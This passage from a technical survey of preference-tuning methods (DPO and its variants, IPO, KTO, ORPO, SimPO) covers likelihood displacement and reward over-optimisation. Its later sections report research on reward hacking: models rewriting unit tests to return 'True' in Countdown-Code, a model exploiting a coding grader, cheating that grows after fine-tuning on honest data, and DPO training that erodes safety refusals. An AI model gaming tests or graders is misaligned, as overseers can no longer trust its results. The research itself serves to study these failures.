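One possible explanation involves the network's last layer, which scores each token by taking the dot product of the current hidden state and the token's vector, called its *unembedding*. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden state in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, where whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out. This raises the score of every token whose unembedding points in that direction.

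Here is an invented case with two-dimensional vectors. The first number stands for negative meaning and the second for some feature of style.

| Token | Vector | Product with $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} = (-0.5,\, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| Never | (1.5, −1) | −2.75 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 2.5 |

"Never" is slightly more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" moves towards "Yes", whose score rises the most. If "No" and "Yes" already had nearly all the probability, "No" loses some of it to "Yes". The example leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves, which favour "No". In the real models, Razin and colleagues found that the larger part of the difference vector was always unrelated to the preferred token. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma, that part had length 3.14, while the part along "No" had length 0.16.

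These results are a little less alarming than they look, because the table gives the largest fall between any two steps and some falls were temporary. In OLMo, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". In Gemma, the probability of "No" ended 0.84 higher than it started. The tests show that a preference between near-synonyms can push a model towards the opposite answer, but they don't show that the model stays there.

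### Similar answers and lost refusals

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Add up the model's hidden states over the preferred answer to get $H_w$, and over the rejected answer to get $H_l$. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition for the preferred answer to become less likely, with hidden states in place of gradients. The trainer can compute it for a whole dataset in one forward pass.

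They tested the score on UltraFeedback by training separate models on groups of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. Training lowered the probability of the preferred answers more in groups with higher scores, and raised it in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the edit distance between the two answers nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted these changes. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one. Hidden states for different answers nearly always have a positive inner product, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score.

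In the most worrying result, training models to refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues took about 370 unsafe prompts and sampled two answers to each from the model itself. They preferred refusals to harmful answers and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts. In one example, both of Llama's sampled answers declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training to prefer one of those refusals, the model wrote the email.

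The data contained nothing to encourage harmful answers, and the training had no competing goal of helpfulness. However, Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate at which training was stable, about eight times the one used for DPO-Shift, and this may have made the damage larger than it would be at a lower rate. They also acknowledge that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many ordinary settings.

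### When a fall is expected

A fall in the preferred answers can also be a normal part of learning. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that developers often run SFT on the preferred answers first and use the result as the reference model. If SFT has reproduced their distribution, these answers are in effect samples from the reference, and their average implicit reward is

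$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The average starts at zero and must fall as soon as the policy changes, because a KL divergence is never negative. SFT has already made these answers as likely, on average, as they can be.

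Even the ideal RLHF policy shows this fall. In the earlier example with three answers, the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the optimal ones were 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The best answer becomes more likely, but the log ratio averaged over answers sampled from the reference is −0.43 nats.

The experiments fit the argument. On Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and rejected answers fell when SFT came before DPO, whereas those of the preferred answers stayed above zero without SFT. In their paper on scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues then plotted win rates against the fall in the preferred answers' likelihood, for models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Win rates first rose as the preferred answers became less likely, and began to drop only after a certain point. Some loss of likelihood therefore seems necessary for improvement under this training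 recipe.

This shows that a fall isn't always a fault, but it doesn't explain every case. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not gone through SFT. In one such test, the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to nearly zero. The size of the fall also matters. In the refusal experiment, the log-probability of Llama's preferred answers fell by 48 nats on average. Those answers were the model's own samples, so the formula roughly applies, and it implies a very large move away from the reference. By comparison, best-of-1,000 sampling moves a model by about 5.9 nats, though that figure measures the divergence in the other direction.

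### Changing the loss

Several remedies make the loss depend on more than the gap. The simplest adds an SFT term on the preferred answer, as SLiC-HF did:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference. Its margin is

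$$\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\hat r_\theta(y_w)\big).$$

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1, which weakens the push against that answer. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bounded DPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. This limits how much the loss can fall when training pushes the rejected answer's probability towards zero.

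The two outcomes from the start of this section, which DPO can't tell apart, show the differences. A larger margin means a lower loss.

| Method | Margin if preferred −10, rejected −17 | Margin if preferred +2, rejected −5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| DPOP, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Bounded DPO, equal mixture | −0.93 | 0.27 |

The SFT term does not change the margin, but it adds $12\alpha$ to the loss of the first outcome relative to the second. Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. In the gradient, the preferred answer has a weight of at most $\beta$ from DPO and exactly $\alpha$ from the SFT term. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the SFT term's weight is at least ten times DPO's, and the ratio increases as the margin grows because DPO's weight shrinks. Cho and colleagues warn that training then turns into imitation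 of the preferred answers and may move the policy far from its reference. But in their plots of the loss, $\alpha$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's behaviour almost unchanged. The best value also varies between models. For refusals, Razin and colleagues settled on 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

Cho and colleagues object that under DPOP the policy can still compensate by making the rejected answer even less likely. In the table's first outcome, the margin would return to 0.70 if the rejected answer's log-probability fell by 27 nats instead of 17. Bounded DPO prevents this. With an equal mixture, if the loss falls at every step, the preferred answer can never drop below half its original probability. But the proof covers only a dataset with a single pair, where the loss is lowest when the model always gives the preferred answer, as in imitation.

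In DPO-Shift, Yang and colleagues show that when the gradients of the two answers point in broadly the same direction, lowering $f$ makes preferred answers more likely but reduces the margin. The gradients met this condition in 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. They also trained two models with many values of $f$ and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, with GPT-4o marking the answers out of 10.

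| Training | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.519 | 7.044 |

Yang and colleagues tried ten fixed values of $f$, of which three beat DPO on Llama and none did on Qwen. Yet at $f = 0.95$, the model's perplexity on preferred answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Reversing most of the displacement thus did little to improve the answers. DPO-Shift did better in a separate comparison, but there they told the judge to consider how close each answer was to a reference answer, which favours a method that keeps such answers likely. Setting $f$ to 1.05 made Llama write unreadable text.

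### Changing the data

A developer can remove the pairs that cause the problem instead of changing the loss. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This left fewer than 20 pairs, most of which contained one refusal and one harmful answer. Training on them raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

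| Training | Llama: change in preferred answers | Gemma: change in preferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −48.1 nats | −59.2 nats |
| DPO with an SFT term | +28.6 nats | +20.2 nats |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −27.7 nats | −45.7 nats |

After similar pairs were filtered out, the preferred answers still became much less likely, but the models refused more often. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals, because the two answers in each remaining pair were clearly different. This filtering leaves most of the data unused, and keeping more than 15% of the pairs lowered refusal rates again. A developer who wants to teach fine distinctions between good answers also can't simply discard every similar pair.

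Researchers are still working on displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to remedy it by changing the divergence from which DPO derives its loss. For models that handle images and text, *ACPO* (2026) puts most of the training pressure on the rejected answer. The implicit reward of the preferred answers dropped markedly after step 1,000 under DPO but stayed level under ACPO. A steady implicit reward is weak evidence of safe behaviour, though, since the filtered refusal models improved while theirs was falling. Sampling answers from the trained model shows more directly where the probability went.

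## What do the later preference losses change?

The remedies for likelihood displacement adjust the DPO loss but keep its assumptions. DPO assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that feedback comes as pairs of answers, that every pair has a winner, and that a frozen reference model is available. In 2023 and 2024, researchers published many losses that drop at least one of these assumptions.

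### When one answer always wins

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 90% of people prefer A to B, the reward gap is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If everyone prefers A, no finite gap is large enough, because the logistic function reaches 1 only at infinity. The RLHF-optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, so an infinite gap drives B's probability to zero no matter how heavily $\beta$ weights the KL penalty.

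This case is common because many datasets have only one label per pair, and a single label always looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues analysed the problem in 2023. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts their argument that RLHF's separate reward model had been an important source of regularisation, which DPO removes.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the chance of winning a comparison instead of a reward:

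$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the source of the competing answers and $\tau$ does the job of $\beta$. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty always matters. The definition also needs no hidden rewards. For a dataset of pairs, the objective leads to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_w - h_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right],$$

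where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log ratios of policy to reference for the preferred and rejected answers.

To see where the target comes from, suppose A and B are the only answers, $\mu$ gives each half the time, and A always beats B. Half the time A is compared with B and wins, and half the time it is compared with itself, which counts as half a win. Its average win rate is therefore 3/4, and B's is 1/4. Dividing the difference of 1/2 by $\tau$ gives the target of $1/(2\tau)$.

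The table shows the target increase in the log-probability gap between A and B under each loss, in nats, with $\beta$ and $\tau$ both set to 0.1.

| Share who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

If A and B start out equally likely, IPO stops when A has 99.3% of the probability. If the gap overshoots the target, IPO's squared loss shrinks it back toward the target, which neither DPO nor the hinge loss does.

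There is little direct evidence for IPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment with a few options, in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it. Like DPO, IPO can leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens even at zero loss if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\tau)$ nats. IPO does not prevent displacement either, because it too controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward* (2023) points out.

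### Learning from single answers

Chatbot users are more likely to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down than to compare two answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such data. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, care less about each further step away from it, and feel losses more strongly than gains.

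KTO applies this to the log ratio $r = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. The value of an answer is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good,} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is bad,} \end{cases}$$

and training maximises its average. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad answers count. Kahneman and Tversky's own formula uses a power of the gain or loss, which made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues put the logistic function in its place.

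The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log ratio over the policy's own answers. A good answer therefore gains value only if its log ratio rises faster than this average. If a broad change to the model raises that log ratio but also moves other answers away from the reference model, $z_0$ rises too and the value stays the same.

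Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling, so the trainer estimates it. It matches each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. The estimate is biased but takes little compute, and the trainer treats it as a constant when computing gradients.

KTO is most unusual in how it treats examples that the policy gets badly wrong. In the table, a positive number means that the policy gets the example right. For KTO, the number is $\beta$ times the distance from the reference point, and for DPO it is the margin between the two implicit rewards.

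| Position | Weight of the update, KTO | Weight of the update, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the model gets most wrong, while KTO nearly ignores such examples. Ignoring them helps if they are mislabelled. If they are correct but hard, the model may never learn them, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. For that case, they suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

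The main KTO experiments split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, though the difference was significant only at 7 and 30 billion. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. DPO without SFT produced much longer, rambling answers.

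When KTO's training data comes from split preference pairs, KTO might still benefit from having both answers to each prompt. In one test of this, the 7-billion-parameter Llama trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart after 90% of the good answers were discarded and the rest were given 13 times the weight of the bad ones. Another test kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. Mistral 7B trained with KTO on the remaining data won 63.1% of comparisons with the SFT targets, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were nearly four points, so KTO with one answer per prompt did about as well as DPO here, not clearly better.

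The largest difference between KTO and DPO was on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. KTO raised a Mistral-based model's score from 39.0% to 53.5%, while DPO raised it to 40.0%. Fixing the reference point at zero cut KTO's score to 49.5%. KTO is harder to set up than IPO, though. *SimPER* (2025) counts three settings for KTO and one for IPO. KTO's best learning rate is also usually two to ten times DPO's.

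### Training without a reference model

The reference model takes up memory and adds a forward pass for every answer. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) removed both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. They had noticed that SFT on preferred answers alone also made the rejected answers more likely, because both were written in the same general style. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) therefore adds a mild penalty to SFT.

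Let $\bar p$ be an answer's typical token probability, meaning the exponential of its average log-probability per token. Its odds are $\bar p/(1 - \bar p)$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar p_w \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\bar p_w/(1-\bar p_w)}{\bar p_l/(1-\bar p_l)}\right).$$

If $\bar p$ is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the penalty before weighting is 0.51. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 in their main runs. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the SFT term adds 0.69 to the loss and the penalty adds only 0.05. The model is thus mostly imitating the preferred answers, which keeps its text sensible without a KL penalty.

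Mistral 7B trained with ORPO won 12.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.0% for Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with SFT and then DPO. The standard errors are about one point, so ORPO roughly matched the two-stage recipe in a single stage. Hong and colleagues' own DPO run on Llama 2 produced text that they couldn't evaluate, so it can't serve as a baseline.

Later work gives less support for merging the stages. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, show that ORPO's penalty already contains a term that raises the preferred answer's likelihood, so the extra SFT term may be redundant. They got better results by running SFT first, then training on the penalty alone, scaled by $\beta$.

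Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, kept the SFT stage and dropped only the reference model. Their simple preference optimisation (SimPO) scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, as RRHF does, and asks the preferred answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(p_w - p_l) - \gamma\big)\big],$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are these averages for the preferred and rejected answers.

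In the pair from the discussion of RRHF, the preferred answer averages −1.1 nats per token and the rejected one −1.5. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$, the scores are −2.75 and −3.75. The preferred answer leads by 1.0, which is less than the margin $\gamma$, and the loss is 0.91. When the lead reaches the margin, the update still has half its full weight, so training on the pair continues. RePO's hinge would end training on the pair at that point.

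Meng and colleagues argue for the score because it resembles the likelihood that guides generation. Among UltraFeedback pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the preferred answer had the lower average log-probability almost half the time. This argument is strongest for methods that search for likely text, since ordinary sampling produces answers according to their total probability, not their average per token.

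Removing length normalisation from SimPO reduced a Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9% and made its output long and repetitive. Removing the margin instead reduced the win rate to 16.8%.

SimPO drops the reference model, so nothing in its loss keeps the policy near its starting point. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SimPO as DPO with a constant in place of the reference model, plus the margin and the length normalisation. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of large models to keep the policy close. In their single-pass training runs, the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small, and a larger $\beta$ reduced it. They warn that without explicit regularisation a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

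Each method was tuned separately and compared on AlpacaEval 2, again with win rates adjusted for length. The "base" models had only gone through SFT on public data. For the "instruct" models, which developers had already trained as assistants, the preference pairs came from the models' own answers.

| Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
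| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

In every column, SimPO did best and DPO beat the other three newer methods. But the search covered learning rates only up to $10^{-6}$, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for KTO, so KTO may have been at a disadvantage.

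SimPO also lowered mathematics scores more than DPO did. The Llama 3 base model's score on GSM8K fell from 46.3% to 31.5% after SimPO and to 38.7% after DPO, while ORPO raised it to 50.0%, probably because of its SFT term. SimPO saved only about 20% of the training time and 10% of the memory, and a DPO trainer that computes the reference model's log-probabilities in advance can match its memory use. SimPO also adds a second setting for the developer to tune. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) found both DPO and SimPO more sensitive to $\beta$ than their own method, though they compared values only up to 0.5.

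### Pairs with no winner

Labellers often can't choose between two answers. Developers usually throw such pairs away, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3 with DPO. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces the Bradley-Terry model with older statistical models that allow a draw.

One of these, the Rao-Kupper model, assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below a threshold $\alpha$. If $d$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards, then

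$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \quad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-d - \alpha), \quad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(d - \alpha)\,\sigma(-d - \alpha).$$

Chen, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha = \ln 3$, or about 1.1, so that two equally good answers tie half the time.

| Margin $d$ | Win | Tie | Loss | Win under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 88% |
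| 4 | 95% | 5% | 1% | 98% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's reported outcome. For a win, this is the DPO loss with $\alpha$ as a margin, much like SimPO's $\gamma$. For a tie, training pulls $d$ towards zero, so the ratio between the two answers' probabilities moves back towards its value under the reference model.

The researchers tested this on translation with a 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear preference pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They also tested it on summarisation. That data had no tie labels, so they used a DPO model to find the closest pair for each post.

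Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better answer treated as the winner, lowered quality at nearly every level of KL divergence. The new losses used the same pairs without this drop and kept the models closer to the reference model. This is a reason to keep ties if drift is a concern, but the main gain was in regularisation rather than text quality.

A label can also be graded, for instance as an estimated probability that one answer wins. If that probability is 0.9, the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of $2.2/\beta$ nats, so graded labels also remove the infinite gap that motivated IPO.

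### Do the differences survive equal tuning?

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested each loss with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and repeated the test on Mistral 7B. They also checked the results on mathematics with Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After tuning, every loss performed about as well as DPO or worse. Losses that scored answers by their probability relative to the reference model performed much like those that used odds.

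Results did depend on whether the loss compared the two answers directly. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all use the difference between the two answers' scores. Losses that raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's independently did worse, mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to prompt-specific biases. If all answers to a prompt tend to score high, the difference between two of them is unaffected, but the offset does affect a loss that scores each answer separately. Their classification doesn't include KTO, which also evaluates answers one at a time.

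Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with the same code and data for every loss, in about 240 runs. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% |
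| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO went from worst to best as the models grew. Li links its lead at 7 billion parameters to formatting, because the test required an exact answer format and SimPO's model followed it most reliably. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs by Li's count, but they used only one model size, so they could not have seen such a reversal.

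SimPO's poor results on the small models are probably due more to the settings than to the loss. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching a margin of 0.5 requires the preferred answer's average log-probability per token to exceed the rejected answer's by 5 nats, which would typically make each of its tokens 148 times as likely as a token of the rejected answer. No realistic model reaches that gap, so all pairs keep nearly the same weight in the gradient throughout training, instead of losing weight as they do in DPO.

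Li also compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li puts the effect of the loss at about one point, but the data can't show that the effect is that small. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points, and DPOP, one of the remedies for displacement, beat it by 3.9. These gains missed significance only because the test was very strict, to allow for 19 comparisons. A bug also made training end identically in all five runs for 12 of the 20 losses, which undermines the statistics. The study does show that switching losses with default settings is unlikely to bring a large gain.

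Any gain may also be limited to the task in the training data. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

The choice of data and model has much larger effects. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) replaced DPO with SimPO on the same 8-billion-parameter model and preference pairs, this time tuning SimPO's settings near the recommended range. The table compares the result with Li's and with the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues on refreshing DPO's training answers. The tests differ, so only the rough sizes of the effects are comparable.

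| Change | Test | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| DPO to SimPO, same data and model (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*) | Average of 11 benchmarks | About −1 |
| SFT only to SimPO (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*) | Average of 11 benchmarks | +5.2 |
| DPO to SimPO at 7B (Li) | GSM8K | +2.0 |
| Old answers to answers refreshed every 10 updates, both with DPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | AlpacaEval 2 | +28.4 |
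| 0.5B to 7B parameters, before any of this training (Li) | GSM8K | +56.3 |

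## Do these methods escape over-optimisation?

Training improves a model on some usually imperfect measure of quality. *Over-optimisation* is the fall in true quality that can follow when training optimises that measure too hard. RLHF seems especially prone to this, because the policy keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score and may produce bad ones that score too highly. Training without that loop might avoid the problem.

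Dong and colleagues expect RAFT to help against *reward hacking*, the exploitation of flaws in a score, because a developer can read the filtered answers before the model trains on them. They also suspect that selecting answers by rank makes RAFT less sensitive than PPO to errors in the scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that this kind of over-optimisation doesn't arise in DPO, because no reward model scores new answers during training. The experimental results are less encouraging than these arguments.

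### Best-of-n and PPO against a known truth

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of answers, which is too expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, with either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

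The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gains:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$, which is not the KL coefficient here, sets how quickly that gain wears off. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines more slowly. The table uses invented coefficients, with $\alpha = 1$ for best-of-n, $\alpha = 0.6$ for RL and $\beta = 0.2$ for both.

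| KL divergence in nats | True gain, best-of-n | True gain, RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.39 |

This helps filtering only if the developer stops after one round. Moving the model 25 nats in a single round would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Repeated rounds move it much further with far fewer samples. Five perfectly learned rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to best-of-32,768, or 9.4 nats, which is already past the peak in this example. Dong and colleagues ran best-of-8 for 15 to 18 rounds, though their model learned each round imperfectly and so moved less per round.

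Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because a policy can change a great deal in ways unrelated to the reward, so the table does not show that RL is safer. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike, although PPO peaked somewhat higher.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not make over-optimisation worse. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues say this may depend on their PPO settings.

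### A flawed score in a filter or a control token

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are bad but get the highest scores because they exploit a flaw in the scorer. Best-of-8 picks an exploit whenever the eight answers include one, which happens 7.7% of the time. If fine-tuning reproduces the selected answers perfectly, the next round starts with 7.7% exploits.

Control tokens have the same weakness, because conditioning on the top token makes the model produce answers like those a filter would keep. With five quantiles, Quark's first sort puts every exploit in the top fifth, where exploits make up 5% of the answers. Quark also keeps its old samples, so the exploits spread more slowly.

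| Round of selection | Exploits after best-of-8 | Exploits under Quark's top token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 5% |
| 2 | 47% | 15% |
| 3 | 99% | 35% |
| 4 | 100% | 70% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

A pass/fail score carries less risk of over-optimisation than a graded one. The filter is equally likely to keep an exploit that passes and a genuine solution that passes, so it preserves their proportions on any one prompt. Exploits can still make up most of the training data for hard problems, where the model produces few genuine solutions.

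Control tokens have had little testing of this kind. The Quark experiments used the same toxicity classifier for training and for the main measurement, so only the human ratings could have revealed an exploit. Gao and colleagues list Decision Transformers among the methods still to study, and suggest comparing the proxy score a user requests with the true score the model achieves. This comparison could be useful because one trained model offers several tokens. In the example, the second-best token stays free of exploits until the fifth sort, so a developer who noticed the problem could switch tokens without retraining.

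The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning with a label in the prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks under a "Programmer" system prompt exploited the grader 49.8% of the time under that prompt. Penalising the model for departing from the original model's answers under the default prompt reduced exploitation to almost zero under all four prompts tested and preserved most of the accuracy gain. So a label alone doesn't prevent the model from learning an exploit, but it gives the developer a separate, unlabelled behaviour to protect. Whether the same penalty would help a model trained by likelihood is an open question.

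### Does reading the filtered data help?

Inspection works best when exploits are common and obvious. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show in *Countdown-Code* how a few exploits can get through a filter. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in a code file, with a second file that tests the solution. The model can edit both, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to return "True". They collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. In about 1.2% of these, the model had cheated, often after failing to find a real solution.

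Someone who read 50 randomly chosen filtered solutions would have a 55% chance of seeing no cheating. Reading 250 would reduce that chance to about 5%. Reading that many is feasible, and the cheats were blatant, so Dong and colleagues' advice would probably have worked here if someone had read enough samples.

Fine-tuning on filtered answers can also make a model cheat more, even when a careful reader would approve every answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, GPT-4o-mini wrote programs for tasks in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A system prompt encouraged it to pass the tests even by special-casing them. The researchers kept only honest programs, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on them without the system prompt. The model then cheated more often than before on new tasks of the same kind.

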